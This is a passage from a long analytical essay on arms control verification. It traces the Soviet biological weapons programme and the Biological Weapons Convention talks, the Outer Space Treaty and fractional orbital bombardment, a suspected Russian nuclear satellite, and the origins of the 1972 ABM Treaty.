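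The accident also shows that shared danger does not always lead to restraint. Soviet leaders had known for decades that germs could harm their own people. In the late 1930s a scientist named Abram Berlin caught plague in a weapons laboratory and travelled to Moscow before he felt ill. He infected two others, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island and continued the work.

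### The defection, the admission and the failed inspections

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He gave the British and Americans information that satellites had not, and in March 1990 they asked Moscow to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister about it.

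Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg cites Politburo papers as proof that Gorbachev knew about it. The papers also describe a plan, under discussion since November 1986, to destroy the stockpile but keep everything else. Gorbachev's control was weak by then. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the Politburo.

In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. Leitenberg says that Yeltsin did neither, and that the same officers had advised him in January to continue the programme.

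After more defections, Britain and the United States pressed Russia into the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, in which Russia agreed to let them into the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange the visits, and the talks ended in 1996 with the military sites still closed. American and European donors had more success at the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites that they paid to convert to civilian work. They were able to visit these sites and were satisfied that the work there was legitimate.

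Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories remained closed and that outsiders could not tell whether they still did offensive work. He and Zilinskas had called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Many Soviet officers doubted that the United States had really stopped. This doubt may have helped them justify their own programme, but it is a weak explanation for why the programme existed. The Soviet Union began its work in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had such a programme. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, yet the Soviet work continued for two decades.

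The United States gave Moscow some reason for its doubts. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

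Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg's judgement seems to have shifted. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes his book with Zilinskas as suggesting that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later he concluded, from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These claims are compatible if the messages influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it kept a programme. He also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the operation, but this is weak evidence about a decision made some fifteen years earlier. The deception is hard to dismiss entirely, because it was running in the months when Soviet leaders were considering the expansion.

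Institutional interests explain more. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and Zilinskas argues that scientists who wanted genetic engineering chose to "play the military card" to get it. Leitenberg names the groups that kept the programme going: a few senior members of the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. These groups help to explain why the programme outlasted Brezhnev, who approved its expansion, and survived Gorbachev, who agreed to deep cuts in other weapons. This account may overstate the role of scientists, because it relies heavily on interviews with scientists. The generals who could correct it have not spoken, except to deny that the programme was offensive.

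Secrecy let the Soviet Union cheat at little risk. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement compares a cheater's expected punishment with its expected gain. For Soviet biological work, τ, the chance that monitoring detects secret arming, was close to zero. But S, what the cheater stands to lose, was also small, because the United States had given up its weapons before the treaty and had no wish to rebuild them, whatever Moscow did. If S is zero, even perfect monitoring brings no punishment, and cheating is worthwhile whenever its expected gain exceeds its cost. Inspections would therefore have been enough only if someone had also been willing to punish Moscow for what inspectors found.

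In practice S was never quite zero, because exposure could damage relations with the West. S grew after 1989, when Moscow wanted Western help and Western pressure began to have some effect.

### Whether the United States lost by complying

In peacetime the United States lost almost nothing. The Soviet weapons could not reach most of its territory, and it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked. Soviet leaders also never used the programme to threaten anyone, which would have meant admitting it existed.

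The risk was that in a European war, American and allied troops would face germs for which they had no vaccine. The Soviet reserve plants were designed to start mass production in the run-up to such a war. But an American stock of anthrax would not have protected those troops. Vaccines, masks and detectors would have done more, and Laird had proposed to halve the research budget in 1970. If Washington made a mistake, it was probably spending too little on these defences after giving up the weapons.

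An American biological arsenal might have deterred the Soviet Union from using its own, but Nixon's advisers had judged that the United States did not seem to need one for this purpose. Nothing Pasechnik revealed makes biological weapons look like a better deterrent than nuclear weapons. Keeping the arsenal would also have given the Soviet programme a real justification in place of the false one created by American deception.

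The United States also gained from the convention. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons spread less widely than many had feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. It is hard to know how many countries would have built them otherwise. But officials in 1969 had seen the danger that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons, and because Soviet cheating was secret, it did little to encourage those countries to do so. Leitenberg adds that virtually nothing from the Soviet programme spread to other countries.

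### Verification since the Cold War

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would add legally binding checks to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that its visits and declarations would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is unusually severe in biology, because a visitor who learns enough about a laboratory to rule out weapons may also learn which germs the host's vaccines cannot stop.

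Work on verification then stalled for two decades. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Its draft report would set up another group to work out possible measures, some of which might be legally binding, but would not itself create a verification system.

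Even this is uncertain. During the August 2026 session the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding", and Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the talks in recent sessions. By the end of that month delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text, though they can still reopen any of it until they adopt the whole text. Five negotiating days remain, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and the United Nations has scheduled them for 7 to 11 December. The group must report to a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

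President Donald Trump appeared to change the American position on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that AI would not solve the verification problem but that diplomats should use the president's interest before it faded.

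The administration has done little to develop the proposal. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, led an American lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in the convention's voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, without connecting it to AI. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session record no American proposal for an AI system.

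Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help the parties compare the information they already share, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Software that searches published papers and trade records might detect an odd pattern of purchases. Such software would have had little useful evidence in the Soviet case, because the government controlled what scientists published and the purchases looked civilian. Checking for small or hidden AI projects raises a similar difficulty.

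Governments could also be more open without waiting for a treaty. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park proposes that states voluntarily reveal more about their biodefence programmes and classified biological research. He argues that one country could begin alone at low risk, though the step would be worth more if several took it together.

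## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

The United States and the Soviet Union declared in 1963 that they would not station nuclear weapons in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the promise legally binding. The ban has no inspectors, but there is no evidence that either superpower broke it during the Cold War. The later Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. American officials now say that Russia is developing a satellite that would violate the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

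### What a bomb in orbit offered

A bombardment satellite would have carried a nuclear warhead around the earth until its owner ordered it down. In the late 1950s some American officers and writers saw this as the natural next step after the long-range missile. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space policy, they argued that the warhead could reach its target within minutes of the order, that a satellite would be hard to attack, and that the system would need few people or bases on the ground. A journalist at the *Los Angeles Times* thought orbital bombs might make accidental war less likely, because a president whose weapons were safe from surprise attack could take time to check an alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, complained that most opponents had never considered the weapon on its merits. He thought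 it might make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less sure of getting away with a surprise attack.

Orbital mechanics made a bomb in orbit harder to use than it sounded. A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometres a second, and a bomb released from it stays in orbit alongside it. To bring the bomb down, the owner has to fire a rocket against the direction of travel. Robert Buchheim of RAND told Congress that dropping a warhead straight down would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion, but that the problem became reasonable if the warhead could descend over several thousand miles. On such a long, shallow descent, a small error in the rocket's thrust or timing can make the warhead miss by a wide margin.

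The satellite would also spend most of its time out of reach of its target. A low orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the earth turns 22.5 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last, and the satellite would come near a given target only a few times a day. To be able to strike at any moment, the owner would need many satellites, each requiring an expensive launch, while a single missile in a silo is always within range. The owner would also have to control live warheads by radio, with no technician there to guard or repair them, and an enemy could predict their paths.

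In 1955 the National Security Council thought that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for bombing targets on earth, and other American officials later reached the same conclusion. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans, although two of its generals objected that the Soviet Union might pursue it. The CIA judged in 1962 that until the end of the decade such weapons would be inferior to intercontinental missiles in accuracy, reaction time, flexibility and vulnerability, though the Soviet Union might put one in orbit for propaganda. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and at sea.

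### Starfish Prime

At 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. A Thor rocket had carried it from Johnston Island, about 1,450 kilometres from Honolulu. The test, called Starfish Prime, was one of a series the military hoped would show how nuclear explosions in space affect missiles, satellites and communications. The sky over Hawaii turned green, then pink, then deep red. Streetlights went out on Oahu, and the United States lost contact with Australia for twenty minutes.

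The damage in orbit lasted much longer. The earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, and these ruined the solar cells of satellites that passed through it. Buono lists six affected satellites: the Soviet Kosmos 5, Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and four American satellites used for science, weather forecasting, navigation and communications. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight satellites damaged or destroyed, out of 24 then in orbit, and says the radiation lingered for five years. On either count, one bomb harmed about a quarter or more of the world's satellites, and most of those known to be affected belonged to the United States, which had set it off.

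Within a month President John F. Kennedy was asking whether more such tests would endanger American astronauts and the moon landing he had promised. He told his advisers to hold off on any test that might interfere with the astronaut Walter Schirra's coming flight, and to cancel others if they could. He also said there was little use in complaining to the Russians about electrons in orbit and then adding more. The Soviet Union also harmed itself that October, when its 300-kiloton explosion above Kazakhstan sent a surge through 350 miles of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

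In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water. The treaty did not prohibit putting a bomb in orbit without exploding it, so keeping bombs out of orbit required a separate agreement.

### From a speech to a treaty

Both superpowers had already proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space, but only as part of general disarmament, a distant prospect. In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised the Americans by proposing a separate ban. On 26 May Kennedy ordered officials from several agencies to form a committee on space negotiations, named NSAM 156 after the memorandum that created it. According to Buono, the committee at first advised him to oppose a separate ban because it would not provide for inspections. In July Kennedy asked whether the United States had to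 insist on inspection in every field. He wanted the committee to consider a mere declaration that each side would check by national technical means.

On 5 September 1962 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. This came close to unilateral renunciation, but Gilpatric warned that the United States would do the same if the Soviet Union put such weapons in orbit first.

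The Joint Chiefs opposed a formal ban, arguing that it would set a precedent for arms control without inspection and that the Soviet Union could use the time to develop an orbital weapon in secret. The CIA feared that Moscow would try to include spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. On 17 October, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed the ban to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington. They replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

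Moscow dropped this demand after it signed the test ban, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, a short history by the Federation of American Scientists. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff, the State Department official who had served as secretary of the NSAM 156 committee, that his government still worried about inspections. Garthoff told him that the United States would not insist on them. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. Porteous gives much of the credit to Garthoff's initiative. Kennedy had accepted a ban without inspection almost a year earlier, so Garthoff's contribution was to make sure Moscow knew this.

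By then the Soviet Union had also stopped objecting to American spy satellites, partly because its own were proving useful. Buono considers this Washington's biggest gain. American officials had wanted other governments to distinguish satellites that were weapons from those with other military uses, such as reconnaissance, and a ban on bombs in orbit made that distinction.

On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, a non-binding call for all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of space. In June 1966 both superpowers submitted draft treaties. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force on 10 October.

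The parties promise in Article IV "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, and not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The article does not forbid nuclear missiles that cross space on the way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit.

### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not inspect

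The United States had more to hide in orbit than the Soviet Union. The existence of its spy satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, was secret until 1992. Defense officials feared that foreign inspectors who came near American spacecraft would learn what the satellites could see. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on President Lyndon Johnson's archives, reports that American negotiators had orders to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Access was never required, because Moscow disliked inspection just as much. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but here the two governments got around it by asking for less transparency.

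American officials could accept the ban because they thought only a large violation would matter. A government paper of December 1966 argued that a single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. A useful orbital force would need many weapons and much supporting activity, which would be extremely difficult to conceal. In early 1967 officials admitted that the United States might miss a small number of bombs, and that a disguised one could be impossible to identify. But they were confident they would detect launches and notice a large force in time to respond.

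The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but complained in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether there were weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They were right that its sensors could not detect such weapons, but they may also have wanted new equipment, because the Air Force was planning a crewed space station that it could offer for inspecting satellites. Even inspection at close range might not have resolved the question. When NASA was asked about inspecting foreign spacecraft, it warned that they might contain booby traps.

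The US government developed anti-satellite weapons as insurance. In August 1963, two months before Resolution 1884, Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, which used Thor missiles with nuclear warheads to destroy hostile satellites. It needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Program 505, based on the Nike Zeus missile, could react in five hours but reached only satellites below 200 nautical miles. Either weapon would have caused another nuclear explosion in space, with effects like those of the recent Starfish Prime test. The Pentagon also planned Program 922, a non-nuclear craft that could approach a satellite and might have carried detectors for nuclear material. It never flew, because the Vietnam War took priority in the budget.

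### The Soviet bomb that flew part of an orbit

Soviet engineers began work on an orbital missile in 1961 and continued after their government endorsed Resolution 1884. By 1965 they had narrowed three designs to one, based on the R-36 intercontinental missile, with a warhead of two to three megatons. Western analysts called it the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back on its target. American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England covered the northern approaches and could give about fifteen minutes' warning. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) would put a warhead into a low orbit, at about 100 miles, on a path that could take it over the South Pole. A rocket would slow the warhead before it completed an orbit, so that it fell on the United States from the south, outside the radars' coverage.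 Khrushchev compared this to expecting a visitor at the front door and having him climb in through the window.

On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty came into force, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was testing a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). He said the tests did not violate the treaty because they carried no nuclear warhead, the vehicle came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit developing weapons. He later explained that Article IV was meant to stop states from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail. A FOBS missile, like any other missile, would stay on the ground until war began.

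Several officials disagreed with McNamara. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* quotes Edward Welsh, who ran the government's space council. He pointed out that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way around the Earth, whether or not it does. State Department officials also argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to complete orbits. A White House adviser worried that McNamara's distinction might cause trouble later, because the Soviet missile could clearly make several orbits if the Soviets wished. The table shows how McNamara's reading classified each kind of weapon.

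| Weapon | Where the warhead waits in peacetime | Path in war | Under McNamara's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | On earth | A high arc through space | Allowed |
| FOBS | On earth | Less than one low orbit | Allowed |
| Multiple-orbit version | On earth | One or more orbits | Unclear: he stressed the partial orbit, but his argument about peacetime would allow it |
| Bombardment satellite | In orbit | Descends on command | Prohibited |

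Welsh had the better argument about orbits. McNamara's argument about peacetime was stronger because he described what each weapon would do to the other side day after day, and the government came to rely on that argument. The State Department later said that even a FOBS test with a live warhead would not have broken the treaty.

Washington had its own reasons to read the ban leniently. It wanted Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it cared about much more than winning an argument with Moscow over weapons in orbit. A lenient reading also protected two American weapons, Program 437 and the planned Spartan missile-defence interceptor, which would both have carried nuclear warheads into space in wartime.

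The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers starting in 1968. By the early 1970s, American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch whichever way the missile flew, so the southern route offered less surprise. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned fractional orbital missiles. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the Soviet Union retired the launchers in the early 1980s. According to Buono, the Soviet Union never put a FOBS warhead in orbit.

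### The return of fractional orbits

In 2021 China flew a hypersonic glide vehicle around the earth. Such craft manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. American officials compared it to FOBS, while China said it had been testing a reusable spacecraft. If the vehicle was a weapon, it could combine the southern approach with the ability to steer after leaving orbit. Russia has also revived the idea. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Russia tested a system meant to evade missile defences in this way.

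By McNamara's reading, none of this breaks Article IV's ban on stationing warheads in orbit, and SALT II no longer binds anyone. The United States would find it hard to claim a violation after insisting for half a century that a missile kept on the ground is legal.

### The suspected Russian nuclear satellite

American officials suspect Russia of preparing a different weapon. It would stay in orbit and explode there to destroy satellites, as Starfish Prime did by accident. In 2024 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. President Vladimir Putin denied it. That April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, arguing that the Council should prohibit all weapons in space.

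American suspicions centre on Cosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched nineteen days before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Moscow says its purpose is scientific. The Daily Beast's *Russia Made Alarming Spacecraft Launch Before Ukraine Invasion* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which American officials said the satellite was unarmed but was testing non-nuclear parts for the weapon. Futurism's *US Military Alarmed by Russian Nuclear Weapon Platform in Orbit* says the *New York Times* later reported that it contained a dummy warhead. If that is true, the test was legal for the reason McNamara gave in 1967, which is that Article IV does not prohibit developing a weapon. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2025) considered it unclear whether Russia was only keeping the option open or had a settled programme leading to deployment.

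On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services now expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*, the satellite had been ready near Moscow for several years. In early November NATO countries had warned one another that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and the German military's space command thought a launch possible in December.

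The journalists did not name their sources, and The Vanguard USA's *German Media* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the account. The German government took the reports very seriously but would not confirm the intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Germany Expresses Concern Over Reports of Russia's Alleged Nuclear Space Weapon*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the reports as unverified claims from unnamed people.

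The evidence for a Russian programme is stronger than the evidence for a launch date. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment that Russia "is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon". That supports the central allegation, although "developing" seems inconsistent with a satellite that had supposedly been finished for years, and the passage gives no launch date. UNN's *Russia may deploy nuclear weapons in space* (2026), which cites the Russian news site Meduza, says that the intelligence concerns Russia's readiness to launch and that no decision to launch has been confirmed.

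At the start of December Russia told the United Nations that it would stop reporting its military satellites, although a 1974 convention requires it to. Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, quotes the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who noticed the change and called it "a very clear statement that they don't want to play anymore". McDowell expects that trackers will still see the satellites but will know less about what each one is for. The change does little practical harm to Article IV, because a government that broke the treaty would be unlikely to report the weapon. On 3 December UNN's *Russia will no longer notify the UN about its military satellites* (2026) carried a headline about the launch of a rocket with Russian military satellites. Russia launches such satellites regularly, so the headline is not evidence that Sputnik-S was on board.

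### What inspectors could find today

Porteous argues that the technical obstacles to checking satellites no longer exist and that the remaining ones are political. Specialists who met in Geneva in May 2026 were more cautious. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's account of the meeting, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), reports that they considered verification difficult but increasingly feasible, with no single method likely to be enough. Tracking a satellite does not show what is inside it. X-raying it takes two inspecting craft lined up with it, which in practice requires the owner's cooperation. A gamma-ray detector can work without the owner's permission, but the inspecting craft has to come close or stay for a long time, and the owner may mistake its approach for an attack.

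Most participants thought reopening the treaty was politically unrealistic. They favoured sharing tracking data and developing accepted practices for inspections, partly because other governments might not believe a finding that came from Washington alone.

### The five conditions for two different weapons

An orbital bomb aimed at the ground had little military value in 1963, because missiles did the same job better. A nuclear weapon aimed at satellites could have much more. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, has said that a nuclear explosion in space would probably disable about a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, and the rest over the following months. These include the satellites of Starlink, the commercial internet network that Ukrainian forces rely on. The weapon's value to Russia depends partly on how easily its enemies could cope with losing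 satellites, so making satellites hardier and replacing them quickly would reduce it.

Starfish Prime had shown the superpowers that nuclear explosions in space endangered them both, since each had satellites and a human spaceflight programme to lose. An explosion today would destroy Russian and Chinese satellites too, but the danger is no longer shared equally. SWP's *Resilience as a Response to Russian Threats in Space* (2026) points out that Europe's armed forces depend on space far more than Russia's do. A Russian government that was losing a war might sacrifice its own satellites to destroy its enemies' satellites.

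Land and sea missiles were complete substitutes for the bombardment satellite, and the superpowers went on building them. Ground-launched missiles can also substitute for an orbiting anti-satellite weapon, because they can carry a bomb into space, as a Thor did in 1962. Russia could therefore threaten satellites without stationing anything in orbit before a war. A bomb already in orbit would give less warning and create more doubt about its owner's intentions, which the Geneva participants considered especially destabilizing. It is hard to judge from outside Moscow whether these advantages are worth openly breaching the treaty, which is one reason to doubt that a launch is certain.

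In the 1960s, both sides could see launches and large deployments, but not the contents of a satellite. That was good enough for a weapon that was useful only in large numbers, but it is not for one that could do its damage alone. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in 1963 that unforeseen events might one day make additional assurance desirable, and one of Kennedy's advisers thought 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. Porteous counts more than 48,600 tracked objects today.

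The ease of breakout has changed the most. An orbital force of the 1960s would have taken many launches, which gave the other side time to respond. Russia could break the ban with one launch, and may already have built the satellite, which Article IV does not prohibit. In Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement, this corresponds to a λ, the chance that a round of cheating succeeds, close to 1. If λ is exactly 1, the condition reduces to δS ≥ δG − k, which compares the benefit Russia would lose (S) with the advantage it would gain (G), less the cost of the attempt (k). The chance of detection, τ, drops out, so better monitoring makes no difference. The formula is only a rough fit, because a hidden payload might not be discovered at once. Still, it suggests that Western governments have more to gain from making their satellites harder to disable, and from deciding in advance how they would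 respond to a launch, than from better ways of inspecting satellites already in orbit.

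## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to leave nearly all of their own territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Missile defences were harder to give up than bombs in orbit, which neither government had seen much use for. When talks began in 1969, the Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow, and the US Senate had just voted money for an American one. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Washington is now planning the kind of nationwide defence that the treaty banned.

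### Why a defence can make a first strike more tempting

A missile defence tracks incoming warheads with radars and tries to destroy them with interceptor missiles. It cannot attack anyone, but strategists called it destabilizing because it would be so useful to a country that had struck first.

Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and that whichever strikes first would destroy all but 50 of the other's. One of them also has 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying the warhead it aims at. If the owner of the interceptors strikes first, it can fire two at each of the 50 warheads the rival fires back. A warhead gets through only if both interceptors miss, which happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time, so about 2 arrive. If the rival instead strikes first with all 1,000 warheads, the defender does best by aiming each interceptor at a different warhead, which stops about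 80.

| Who strikes first | Warheads fired at the owner of the defence | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of the defence | 50 | 2 |
| The rival | 1,000 | 920 |

Even without a defence, the owner would suffer less by striking first, because it would face 50 warheads instead of 1,000. But 50 nuclear explosions could destroy a country's largest cities, which should deter almost any leader. If a defence reduced that to two explosions, a leader might not be deterred, especially one who thinks war is coming anyway. The rival can work this out too, which gives it more reason to fire early in a crisis.

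The defence also gives the rival a reason to build more weapons. To be sure that 50 warheads arrive after a first strike, the rival now needs 130 to survive, because the interceptors would stop 80. If only 5% survive, that takes 2,600 warheads instead of 1,000. The rival could instead hide its weapons better, for example by moving them to submarines. If 13% survived rather than 5%, the original 1,000 would be enough.

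These sums overstate how well the defence would work. They assume that each interceptor fails or succeeds independently, but a design fault could make all of them miss. They also leave out decoys. If each of the 50 warheads came with ten balloons that radar could not tell from warheads, the 100 interceptors would face 550 objects. They would hit about 7 real warheads and let 43 through. A government therefore cannot count on its defence working as well as calculated. Because its rival cannot count on the defence failing either, even a defence that might not work can alarm the rival while giving its owner little protection.

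### From Galosh to a tied vote

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a ring of interceptors around Moscow, which NATO called Galosh. Each interceptor carried a nuclear warhead, because the guidance systems of the time could not reliably steer it into another warhead. In November 1966 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was deploying the system, and pressure grew for the United States to build its own. President Lyndon Johnson did not want to pay for one on top of the Vietnam War and his domestic programmes. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that Johnson feared conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he and McNamara looked for a limit that would bind both countries.

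They put the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued that if the Soviet Union defended itself, the United States would have to add missiles until it could overwhelm the defence. Kosygin rejected this, saying that defensive weapons protect people and that the two sides should limit offensive ones. His view was natural, particularly for the leader of a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

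Three months later McNamara announced an American system, Sentinel. He had doubts about missile defence, and in the same speech he warned that a defence against the Soviet Union would only lead Moscow to build more missiles. He presented Sentinel as a thin shield against China, which had just tested its first hydrogen bomb. The Army planned to put some of the sites near large cities, where residents protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, but Johnson put them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and he left office before they could start.

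Richard Nixon had promised voters that he would restore American nuclear superiority, and he wanted a missile defence. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed to replace Sentinel with Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites that would protect missile silos as well as cities. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the American lead in computers and electronics would eventually let the United States build a far better defence than the Soviet Union could.

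Many senators thought Safeguard was too expensive and would not work. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had argued publicly in 1968 that an attacker could defeat such systems with cheap decoys. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour.

### How opposing camps in Washington came to support a limit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, thought missile defences were destabilizing and wanted to stop them, but Laird and Packard wanted all twelve Safeguard sites.

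The tied vote led Laird and Packard to conclude that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, and that without a treaty the Soviet Union could keep building while the United States could not. They therefore began to press for a strict limit that would hold Moscow to what Congress was likely to fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

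Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile silos in the Midwest. In 1971 the Defense Department wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and retreated to two for one, while the Soviet delegation held out for equality. The department then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside the American silos, with the Soviet Union still limited to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

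The talks had also stalled because Moscow wanted a treaty on defences, while Washington wanted to stop the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. Cameron writes that Nixon sped up the talks because he needed a success, having little to show for his efforts in Vietnam or his approaches to China. On 20 May 1971 the governments announced that they would combine a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years at about 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet. The Nixon administration accepted fewer launchers because its newer missiles carried several warheads each, and it expected to keep its lead in warheads.

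### The terms

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from defending its whole territory, or any region of it, against ballistic missiles, with two exceptions. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library has the full text.

- Each could have one site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A site could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, within a radius of 150 kilometres. A protocol of July 1974 cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States its silo site in North Dakota, though each had the right to switch once.

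- Neither could develop, test or deploy defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also banned launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly. Each side could go on modernising what it was allowed to keep, and could have 15 launchers at test ranges.

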